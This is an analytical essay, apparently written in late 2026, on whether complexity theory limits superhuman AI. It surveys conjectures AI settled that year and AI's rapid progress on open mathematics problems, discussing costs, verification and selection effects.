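Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026. Fortnow believes that they are not equal and does not expect to see a proof by person or machine, because it would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails. A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that proving the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres also required ruling out every possible arrangement. Fortnow's pessimism is an informed judgment, but it is not evidence of a barrier. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow admits to not foreseeing that AI would be finding proofs within five years.

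### The argument that complexity keeps AI weak

Some writers have inferred from such results that superhuman AI would achieve little. Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than the mind's intelligence. If the difficulty is the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers can design only an AI √2 times as intelligent as they are, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some mathematical problems will always be challenging for computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs.

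In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern reconstructs the argument, starting from the premise that most tasks requiring intelligence are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. On this account, an agent can solve such tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent solves problems only slightly larger than its rivals do. The slightly greater rewards it earns have little effect in the long run, even when added up over many AIs. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers every premise doubtful or false.

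The benefit of more compute depends heavily on how fast the required compute grows with problem size. The table gives the problem size a solver can handle after its compute grows a thousandfold, if it could handle size 100 before.

| Cost of a problem of size n | New size |
|---|---|
| n² | 3,162 |
| n³ | 1,000 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 172 |
| 1.307ⁿ | 126 |
| 2ⁿ | 110 |

When the compute a problem needs grows as 2ⁿ, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the largest solvable n by only about 10, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The complexity argument looks strong here, and encryption is a good example. If an attacker can only guess keys, the defender can cancel out a thousandfold increase in the attacker's compute by making the key ten bits longer. The attacker also needs the exact key, because one that is 99% correct won't decrypt the data.

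Gwern's first reply rests on the fact that most problems don't come from an opponent who makes them as hard as possible. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities, is NP-hard, yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. Programs routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables and clauses. Fortnow draws a similar conclusion in *AI and Intro Theory* and now treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

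An approximate answer is often good enough, too. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. But approximation also has limits. For one problem about covering every link in a network with as few points as possible, an efficient method that always came within less than 1/144 (0.7%) of the best answer would imply that P equals NP. The unique games conjecture, which OpenAI's AI proved in October 2026, extends such limits to many more problems. It implies that doing even slightly better than one of the main current methods is NP-hard, according to Aaronson (2026) in *Shtetl-Optimized*. These limits also concern the worst case, so they weaken Gwern's point about approximation but don't refute it.

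Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, such as the speed of the chips and the quality of the code. If two agents both need 2ⁿ steps but one runs a million times faster, it can handle an n about 20 larger in the same time. A better algorithm can help much more. Before 2026, the best general methods for 3-SAT took about 1.307ⁿ steps in the worst case. The number of steps needed for 40 variables at 2ⁿ is enough for about 104 at 1.307ⁿ. Naam's second essay assumed a fixed amount of computing, but a capable AI could obtain more.

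An agent can often avoid the hard problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow barcodes on the floor. Finally, Gwern argues that a small advantage in each contest can decide a long series of them. A player who wins 55% of games will win a majority of 101 games about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 games 99.9% of the time. When the winner takes everything, as in a race for a patent, being slightly better can also be worth as much as being far better.

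These replies refute the claim that complexity theory alone makes superhuman AI weak. Chess is a counterexample, since perfect play on large boards provably takes exponential time, yet engines play far better than people. But the replies do not show that AI will gain large advantages everywhere. The complexity argument still holds when someone needs an exact answer to a deliberately hard problem and has no easier route.

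### Assumed limits that failed in 2026

Many limits in computer science were conjectures that people had come to treat almost as facts. In the autumn of 2026, AI settled a large number of them, disproving some and proving others. The table shows the status of these conjectures in early December.

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Does 3SUM need about n² steps? | No, n^1.9992 is enough |
| Do all-pairs shortest paths need about n³ steps? | No, n^2.9995 is enough |
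| Does 3-SAT need 2^(cn) steps for some positive c? | No |
| Does linear programming have a strongly polynomial algorithm? | Yes |
| Is the exponent of matrix multiplication 2? | No, it is 2.25 |
| Is the unique games conjecture true? | Yes |
| Is Valiant's conjecture true? | Yes |
| Does P equal NP? | Open |

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of n places. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, and decades of work had sped them up only slightly, without lowering the exponents. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, presented faster algorithms based on a discovery by Anthropic's Claude, which they simplified and strengthened.

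Earlier researchers had shown how to solve both problems by multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers, where only some entries of the result are needed. Standard fast methods compute every entry. The new method breaks the multiplication into smaller and smaller pieces and skips those that don't affect the needed entries. It relies on an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Within ten days, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a shorter argument with smaller savings.

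Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method saves less than 2% of the work on a list of a billion numbers. It would halve the work only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and the new shortest-paths method would do so only for about 10⁶⁰² places. The constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous, make both methods slower than existing ones at any realistic size. Both hypotheses are still false, because they ruled out any reduction in the exponents, and there is no indication that the new exponents, 1.9992 and 2.9995, are the lowest possible.

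The consequences spread to other problems. Researchers had built chains of results showing that a faster algorithm for one problem would give a faster algorithm for another, and had used these chains as evidence that all the problems were hard. The same chains now provide faster algorithms for dozens of problems. Other problems only lost the evidence that they were hard. For example, it is no longer clear whether checking if any three of n points lie on a straight line takes about n² steps.

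The evidence for the old assumptions had been thin. In a draft written two years earlier and published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch's reasons for believing the 3SUM hypothesis amounted to the failure of many attempts and a personal opinion. Gasarch considered the case for P ≠ NP stronger, because a fast method for 3-SAT would solve every other problem in NP.

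A stronger assumption about 3-SAT itself failed three weeks after the 3SUM result. The exponential time hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some positive c. On 5 October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed a related hypothesis about satisfiability among those that their work did not affect. By the end of the month, OpenAI and Anthropic had published refutations of the exponential time hypothesis that disposed of the related one as well. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about

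2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps,

apart from a factor that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but only just. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the algorithm would overtake the old 1.307ⁿ bound only beyond about 10¹⁶⁸ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's version beats even brute force only beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Fortnow expects the new approach never to beat the programs that people already use for satisfiability.

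Linear programming is different because the new result settled a major question outright. Linear programming finds the best plan under constraints such as budgets and capacities, where every cost and constraint is proportional to the amounts chosen. The known polynomial-time methods took more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. Researchers had long wanted a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose step count is bounded by a power of the number of variables and constraints alone. OpenAI released one on 24 November 2026. Sophie Huiberts counts the question among the two biggest in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). Businesses may notice little at first, because older methods already solve most real linear programs quickly.

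AI also proved new limits. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes n³ multiplications by the school method, and many experts expected that the exponent could eventually fall to 2. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch traces the exponent's fall from 2.37117 in August to 2.25 in October. In late November, OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent for methods built from ordinary arithmetic operations. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he never expected proving any limit above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

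For a 2×2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method built from additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved this in November. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound for an n×n table as 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) steps, where Ω leaves a constant factor in the exponent unspecified. If that factor were 1, the proved minimum for n = 1,000 would be about 3 million steps. The best known method takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so the true minimum could lie almost anywhere in an enormous range.

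Valiant's conjecture is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but proving it does not settle P ≠ NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that he lowered his probability of P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after Valiant's conjecture was proved. These small changes seem reasonable, because the refuted hypotheses were much stronger claims than P ≠ NP. 3-SAT could take far fewer than 2^(cn) steps and still have no polynomial-time algorithm.

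### When checking becomes expensive

A solution can be easy to check even when it is hard to prove that no better one exists. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Anyone with the map data could confirm the length. Proving that no shorter tour existed took researchers until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. So "find a tour of at most this length" is a verifiable task, but "find the shortest tour" may not be. Partial guarantees can help. By June 2003, the researchers had shown that a shorter tour could save at most 69 units, less than 0.01% of the length.

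Computers can check formal proofs with little computation, but the proofs have become far too long for people to read. In September 2026, Claude finished a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to finish it. People can instead check the definitions and the final statement and leave the rest to Lean. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic released its proof of Valiant's conjecture with a notice that no human mathematician had checked it, although a second, independently written program had.

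Proofs in ordinary language lack this safeguard. *Even more on AI and math* describes an AI's solution to a problem that its author, a mathematician, had tried and failed to solve. The mathematician could not see the intuition behind the solution, and the AI found no errors when asked to look for them. Finding another proof eventually seemed easiest. When checking an answer takes more work than producing one, extra attempts by the AI only add to the unchecked work.

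In theory, even very long proofs can be quick to check. The PCP theorem of the 1990s shows that a computer can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker can catch an error with high probability by reading only a few randomly chosen places. But the computer has to do the rewriting first, and the method does not help when the evidence has to come from an experiment.

Repeated attempts can be expensive even with cheap AI if each one must be checked by experiment. If each attempt costs g to generate and v to check, and succeeds with probability p, a success costs (g + v)/p on average. With g at $1 and p at 1 in 1,000, a success costs $1,010 if each check costs one cent, and about $10 million if each check is a $10,000 laboratory test. Making the AI forty times cheaper cuts the first figure to $35 but leaves the second almost unchanged.

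A better AI could still lower the cost by proposing better candidates or finding a cheap preliminary test. If a $1 simulation rejected 99% of the bad candidates and none of the good ones, only about 11 of every 1,000 would need laboratory testing, and a success would cost about $112,000. But if the check is a trial that follows patients for two years, more computing can improve what goes into the trial but cannot shorten it.

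## Mathematics from 2024 to 2026 as evidence

Pure mathematics is the best available test of whether difficulty outgrows capability, because it needs no laboratory experiments or clinical trials and there are always harder problems to try. In July 2024, the best AI systems fell just short of a gold medal in a contest for school students. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field.

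### From school contests to the Riemann hypothesis

The difficulty of the easier problems in this progression can be measured by the time people need to solve them. After the 2025 contest season, an OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that someone very good at mathematics solves a primary-school problem in a second or two. The AIME, an American high school contest, allows about 10 minutes a problem, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) allows 90 minutes. Two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard at the IMO in July 2024, one point short of gold, according to SBS's *160년 난제 리만 가설마저 풀어낸 AI…인간 수학자는 번역가로 전락할까* (2026). A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold.

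Epoch AI built FrontierMath to cover the next range of difficulty. Its problems have answers that a program can check, and they range from advanced undergraduate work in Tier 1 to research-level questions in Tier 4. Leading models solved under 2% of the first version in November 2024. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI was solving problems meant to be solvable only by top experts.

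The first open problems that AI helped settle were minor. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than 1,200 problems, many of which had attracted little attention. An article quoted by HumanProgress reports that AI tools helped move about 100 of them into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025. Most of that help was finding solutions that had already been published. In at least two cases, a language model wrote an original proof with little human input.

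In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a cleaner test, First Proof, by posting ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published (Harvard Gazette, *When you do the math, humans still rule*, 2026). Each solution was about five pages or less. An internal OpenAI model probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. This is one of the few points on the ladder with a proper success rate, but with only ten problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

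AI resolved its first prominent open problem on 20 May 2026. Erdős had asked in 1946 how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. A square grid of 625 points, for example, has 1,200 pairs of neighbours at distance one. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a suitable grid when n is large, but an OpenAI model found arrangements that beat the grid by a factor that grows as a power of n. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that the model found them during routine evaluation. The larger results followed within six months.

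| Date | Test or problem | Result | Months since last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | IMO | Silver standard | |
| July 2025 | IMO | Gold standard | 12 |
| February 2026 | First Proof | At least 5 of 10 | 7 |
| May 2026 | Unit distance problem, open since 1946 | Conjecture disproved | 3 |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | Solved | 4 |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems | Results on 372 | 1 |
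| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859 | Proved | 1 |

The gaps between rows get shorter, but this alone is not evidence of acceleration, because nobody chose the rows in advance and they may not be equally far apart in difficulty. With more rows for 2024 and fewer for the autumn of 2026, the pace would look even.

### Records and typical results

The step from a 90-minute contest problem to one that experts had left unsolved for 80 years looks too large for any steady trend to explain. In mid-2025, METR found that AI time horizons in competition mathematics and similar fields were doubling every two to six months. At those rates, a 90-minute horizon in July 2025 would have reached 5 to 48 hours by May 2026.

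But those horizons are for a 50% success rate, and the unit distance result was a single success. Records depend on how many problems an AI tries as well as on how capable it is. If each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by 2.5, an AI would succeed in about one attempt in 1,000 at a problem 7.5 doublings beyond its horizon. With a 48-hour horizon, that problem would take a person about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. With a 5-hour horizon, it would take about 900 hours.

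A developer that tries thousands of open problems can therefore produce startling records while its model's typical performance improves at the old pace. Such a record is weak evidence of a break in the trend unless the developer also reports how many problems it tried. The calculation cannot establish that the recent records arose this way, because it extrapolates a curve far beyond the tasks it was fitted to.

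### What mathematicians had expected

The timing surprised most mathematicians who had commented on it. In January 2026 Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who follows AI closely, said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that the hardest problems AI could solve were at about contest level. The unit distance result exceeded that level four months later. Also early that year, Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, told a worried student that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). Hairer had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea.

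Terence Tao's prediction came closest. In late 2025 he told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that AI would sweep through hundreds or thousands of conjectures "in the next few years", and that a few of them might be prominent. The sweep came in less than one year. Timothy Gowers had predicted in 2000 that computers would transform pure mathematics over the following century, after a golden age in which they did the routine work. *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Pro has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem on which Gowers had spent considerable time.

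Even in the autumn of 2026, expectations lagged behind AI's progress. In September, Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a short story in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, as Revue21's *Maths et IA* recounts. A story isn't a forecast, but the date was evidently meant to be believable, and it was nine years too late. After OpenAI's October release, the group theorist Xiaolei Wu wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that such a day had come about a year earlier than expected. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the company's own mathematicians were surprised too.

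People can misjudge a steady trend, so their surprise is a poor measure of how abruptly a technology improved. A mathematician who tried a chatbot in January saw a public model running with little compute, while the results that mattered came from unreleased models.

### The release of 6 October

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* (The Indian Express). The model's instructions were to expect open problems and to solve them anyway (thezvi, 2026).

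Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break the results down. The table turns their percentages into approximate counts.

| | Number | Share of results | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Other results | 38 | 10% | 1% |
| All results | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |

The phrase "372 open problems solved" therefore overstates the number of complete solutions by more than half. The last column is approximate, since a family of results may answer more than one of the problems posed. Leech and colleagues add that 9.3% is well below the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A success rate depends on which problems the developer picks, so the lower rate need not mean that the model had got worse.

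Accounts differ on how many of the results came with Lean proofs. Hindustan Times (2026), reprinting an article from The Economist, reports Lean proofs for 127 of 372 problems, or 34%. Leech and colleagues give 42%. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports 300 formalised results and 722 manuscripts, which also gives 42%. The most likely explanation is that the 34% figure counts problems and the 42% figure counts manuscripts. They can both be right if the problems with Lean proofs have about 2.4 manuscripts each, slightly more than the overall average of 1.9. OpenAI said it would keep adding Lean files, so later counts should be higher.

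Readers had found few serious errors by 10 October. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, none of which had a Lean certificate, and repaired 14 others, which together make up about 2% of the manuscripts. The true share of faulty manuscripts is probably higher, since many are more than 100 pages long and experts had only had four days to read them.

Of the 372 results, 78 (21%) were counterexamples, where a computer can try many candidates and needs only one that works. Most of the rest were general arguments, which no search through candidates could replace. This counts against the suspicion some people had that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

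### What the solutions cost

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

Earlier results had cost similar amounts. Google DeepMind's best agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem, according to a passage from its paper quoted on the link-collecting site Backlist. OpenAI's ten results of 1 August, from an early version of Astra, took about $2,000 of tokens. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) gives this as the price of each result, while *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) gives it as the price of all ten. OpenAI's wording, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's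 Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, refers to the total tokens for "these problems", which favours the lower reading of about $200 each.

These prices leave out, or may leave out, the cost of failed attempts. If each of the 353 Erdős problems cost $300 to attempt, the nine solutions cost almost $12,000 each. For the October release, if the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per result and 51 hours per complete solution. A complete solution would then cost between $1,700 and $17,000. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for skilled labour, the higher figure would pay a mathematician for about three weeks. Failed attempts may have run longer than successful ones, but even if they took five times as long, a complete solution would cost less than an academic's annual salary.

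OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, between 6,500 and 130,000 times the average for an October result. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* puts the cost at millions of dollars for OpenAI's whole effort on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* cites estimates that AI companies are spending tens of millions on such problems.

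Drawing a curve of computing against difficulty through these two points requires knowing how many steps of difficulty separate them, and no existing scale measures that. Suppose Navier–Stokes took 30,000 times as much computing as a typical October problem. Each step then multiplied the computing required by 31 if Navier–Stokes was three steps harder, but by only 2.8 if it was ten steps harder.

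OpenAI might also have needed far fewer tokens with a smaller team working for longer. It started on the Millennium problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them, so speed mattered more than efficiency.

The most important October result could have supplied a useful third point, but OpenAI has not published how much computing it took. The Riemann zeta function has infinitely many zeros in a strip of the complex plane where the real part lies between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis holds that they all have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver along each edge of the strip, and the slivers grow thinner higher up the plane. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip. OpenAI says the result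 did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more than three hours of computing.

### Why the average says little about harder problems

Another weakness of the three-hour average is that it covers only problems the model solved before it stopped trying. Suppose the computing that problems require is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with a tenth of them needing 1 to 10 hours, a tenth needing 10 to 100 hours, and so on up to 10 billion hours. A developer that stops after 10 hours on each problem solves 10% of them at an average of 3.9 hours each, while one that stops after 100 hours solves 20% at an average of 21 hours.

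The first pair of figures is close to what OpenAI reported. But a developer would get the same figures if the other 90% of the problems were impossible, or if they all needed exactly 11 hours. The average mostly reflects when the developer stopped. To show how the time needed rises with difficulty, OpenAI would have to publish the share of its 4,000 problems solved at several time budgets, much as pass@k curves show the share solved at different numbers of attempts.

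The October figures do support the narrower conclusion that a problem humans have long failed to solve may not take AI much computing. Hundreds of problems that mathematicians had left open for years needed very little once the model was good enough.

### The hundred most-discussed problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the broadest attempt to put the year in historical context, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

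AI Impacts' older *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that the time to proof is roughly exponentially distributed, with a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 0.7 of every 100 problems a year, or 21 in 34 years, which fits djbinder's count of fewer than 32. Resolving 32% in six months corresponds to a half-life of about 11 months, so the rate was more than 100 times the historical one, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

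djbinder also tested the theory that AI succeeds mainly through counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of the results that people obtained over the past decade. The share for AI almost matches the 21% in OpenAI's release. The two figures overlap, because djbinder's period includes that release, but both count against the theory.

A problem becomes famous when papers mention it often, but fame is a poor proxy for difficulty. Some problems are famous because they are easy to state or because many other results depend on them. AI companies also put more effort into famous problems because solving them brings more publicity. By 19 November 2026, AI had solved or helped to solve 72 of the 1,221 problems on the Erdős list, including 18 without human help, according to SBS. People had solved 340 without AI, so AI had contributed to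 about 8% of the rest. AI resolved a much larger share of the hundred famous problems than of this mixed list, although it should have done worse on them if fame tracked difficulty.

The count of 72 is lower than the roughly 100 Erdős problems that AI had helped to mark as solved by early 2026. This is most likely because literature searches turned up old human proofs, which would fall among the 340 in SBS's figures.

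### Other ways to rank problems

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, based on language models' comparisons of pairs of problems. OpenAI's release included apparent proofs of 90 of the top 500, according to Leech and colleagues. If all 500 were among the 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed, the model succeeded on 18% of them and on about 8% of the others. If OpenAI posed fewer of the 500, the gap was wider. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different definitions of a solved problem, but it suggests that importance, like fame, is a poor guide to which problems are hard for AI. ProofAtlas warns that its ranking does not predict which problems will be solved next.

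Epoch AI took a different approach in its set of open problems, which an editorial board of mathematicians helped sort into tiers of significance (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Each problem has a purpose-built program that can check proposed solutions. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. AI had solved only two problems in the set by about August, when OpenAI was already announcing results in batches of ten.

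That slower progress is useful evidence because Epoch AI chose the problems before anyone had solved them. But the problems cover a narrow kind of mathematics, because such a checking program needs a definite object like a table, a curve or a formula, while most of the October results were general arguments. The tiers also measure how much mathematicians would value a solution, and a valuable result may take little work to find.

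The AI Impacts result undermines the use of a problem's age as a more objective scale of difficulty. If the time to proof follows an exponential distribution, an old problem is as likely to be solved next year as a new one, so its age doesn't indicate how hard it is. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years and the unit distance problem for 80, which does not make the first twice as difficult. One would expect the oldest problems to be the hardest, since easy ones are solved early, but growth in the number of mathematicians may hide that effect by giving old problems a better chance each year than they once had. AI Impacts also warns that its sample has biases, since people remember some conjectures only because they remained unproved for so long.

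### What the published successes leave out

OpenAI released the number of problems it had tried but not the list of those its model failed to solve. In Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Henry Wilton objected that no serious scientific discussion of the tools was possible without information on selection and failure rates. The overall failure rate of about 91% is now known, but a forecaster would need the rate for each field and type of problem. If the failures were concentrated in geometry, for example, the model would have a gap in its skills, whereas a larger budget might be enough if they were spread evenly.

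Public projects are more open about failure. Left to Solve, a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on an open problem, keeps a "graveyard" of unsuccessful attempts. Its totals are still hard to interpret. The site launched on 26 November with tens of thousands of problems and reported 2,616 solutions by the following Monday. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that many of the solved problems were conjectures about number sequences that few people had studied. In other cases, the agents had proved an incorrect Lean translation of the problem.

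A list fixed at a known date guards against picking problems after they have been solved. *TCS500 benchmark*, by Koucký and Rozhoň, collects problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026. For each problem, it gives an estimated probability that a public solution exists and the date of the earliest one found. Anyone can use the list to plot how many problems were solved each month. Some selection bias remains if Koucký and Rozhoň chose problems after reading about their solutions, and the list covers only one field.

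The solved problems also tend to suit the method, and they are not independent. OpenAI's proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. Four more papers cite the result on the zeta function. Within a week of the unit distance result, people adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. Because one new idea can lead to solutions to several problems, 372 results are weaker evidence of broad ability than 372 separate discoveries would be.

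Human involvement varied as well. The October model mostly worked alone from a single prompt, while people helped write up the August results. An academic suggested that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. For the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic guided the approach until near the end, when he says Claude overtook him. Crediting all these results to AI alone overstates what it could do without help. But people gave less help on a typical problem over time, so changes in human guidance cannot explain the rise.

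Alpöge's proof also shows why length is a poor measure of difficulty, since the proof was later shortened about 220-fold while the theorem stayed the same. The original filled 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean, and SBS reports that only 0.5% of this was analytic number theory, the field to which the hypothesis belongs. Arithmetic and algebraic geometry made up 23%. Within days, others had compressed the proof to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

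### A steady climb or a jump

Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August, before the largest results, that many mathematicians speak of a "phase transition" in what AI can do. Counts of solved problems support this view. The number of famous problems resolved rose from about one a year to 32 in six months, and OpenAI's total rose from ten results at the start of August to more than 100 by 21 September.

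Measures of capability rose more evenly. AI went from silver to gold at the IMO in a year, and seven months later it solved half the First Proof problems. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which cover much more than mathematics, began rising faster around 2024 but had no jump in 2026 comparable to the hundredfold rise in solved problems.

Both patterns can come from the same process. Suppose the difficulty of open problems follows a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that an AI solves every problem below its level, which rises by 2 every six months.

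| Time | AI's level | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0.003% |
| 6 months | 4 | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 6 | 2% |
| 18 months | 8 | 16% |
| 24 months | 10 | 50% |

If most open problems lie in a fairly narrow band of difficulty just beyond what people can do, an AI that improves at a constant speed could solve almost none of them for a year and then solve many. Such a band is plausible, since people have already solved the easier problems and tend to pose ones that seem almost within reach.

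Going from 1% to 32% of problems solved requires a gain of 1.9 standard deviations. Nobody has measured how much effective compute one standard deviation corresponds to. If it corresponds to a tenfold increase, the gain requires about 70 times as much effective compute, which is roughly a year's growth at Epoch AI's central estimate. If it corresponds to a thousandfold increase, the gain requires about 400,000 times as much, and capability in mathematics must have jumped.

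The speed of OpenAI's new model is the best evidence that capability itself jumped to some degree. It solved more than 100 open problems within 24 days of the start of its training. However, thezvi quotes a user whose agents had already solved some of the October problems with publicly available models. Earlier models could therefore have solved part of the release if somebody had asked them to. OpenAI could find out how large that part was by giving Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 4,000 problems with the same budget. If the older models solved 5% and the new one 9%, the large number of solutions would be mostly due to the number of problems tried. If the older models solved only 0.5%, it would be mostly due to the new model being much more capable.

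## Whether each gain in AI takes more research than the last

OpenAI's model solved so many open problems partly because it was better than earlier models, so the future cost of solving hard problems depends on the cost of building better models. Developers improve models by using more chips and by doing research that raises software efficiency, the performance they get from a given amount of computing. If each gain in efficiency takes more research than the last, progress slows unless research effort keeps growing. AI can also do some of this research, and the pace of progress then depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

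### Ideas that become harder to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied this problem in other fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of a technology by the research effort behind it, a ratio they call research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research on better corn and soybean seeds grew more than 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields grew by only one or two percent a year.

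Research productivity fell steeply in both semiconductors and corn, yet progress continued because research effort kept growing. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, or roughly five doublings of the technology for each doubling of effort. Corn yields doubled only about once while seed research effort doubled four and a half times, a ratio of about 0.2. Forecasting AI progress therefore requires an estimate of this ratio as well as knowing that research is getting harder.

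### A model of research and its returns

Economists often describe this process with a simple equation. If A is software efficiency and R is research effort, then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up research. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

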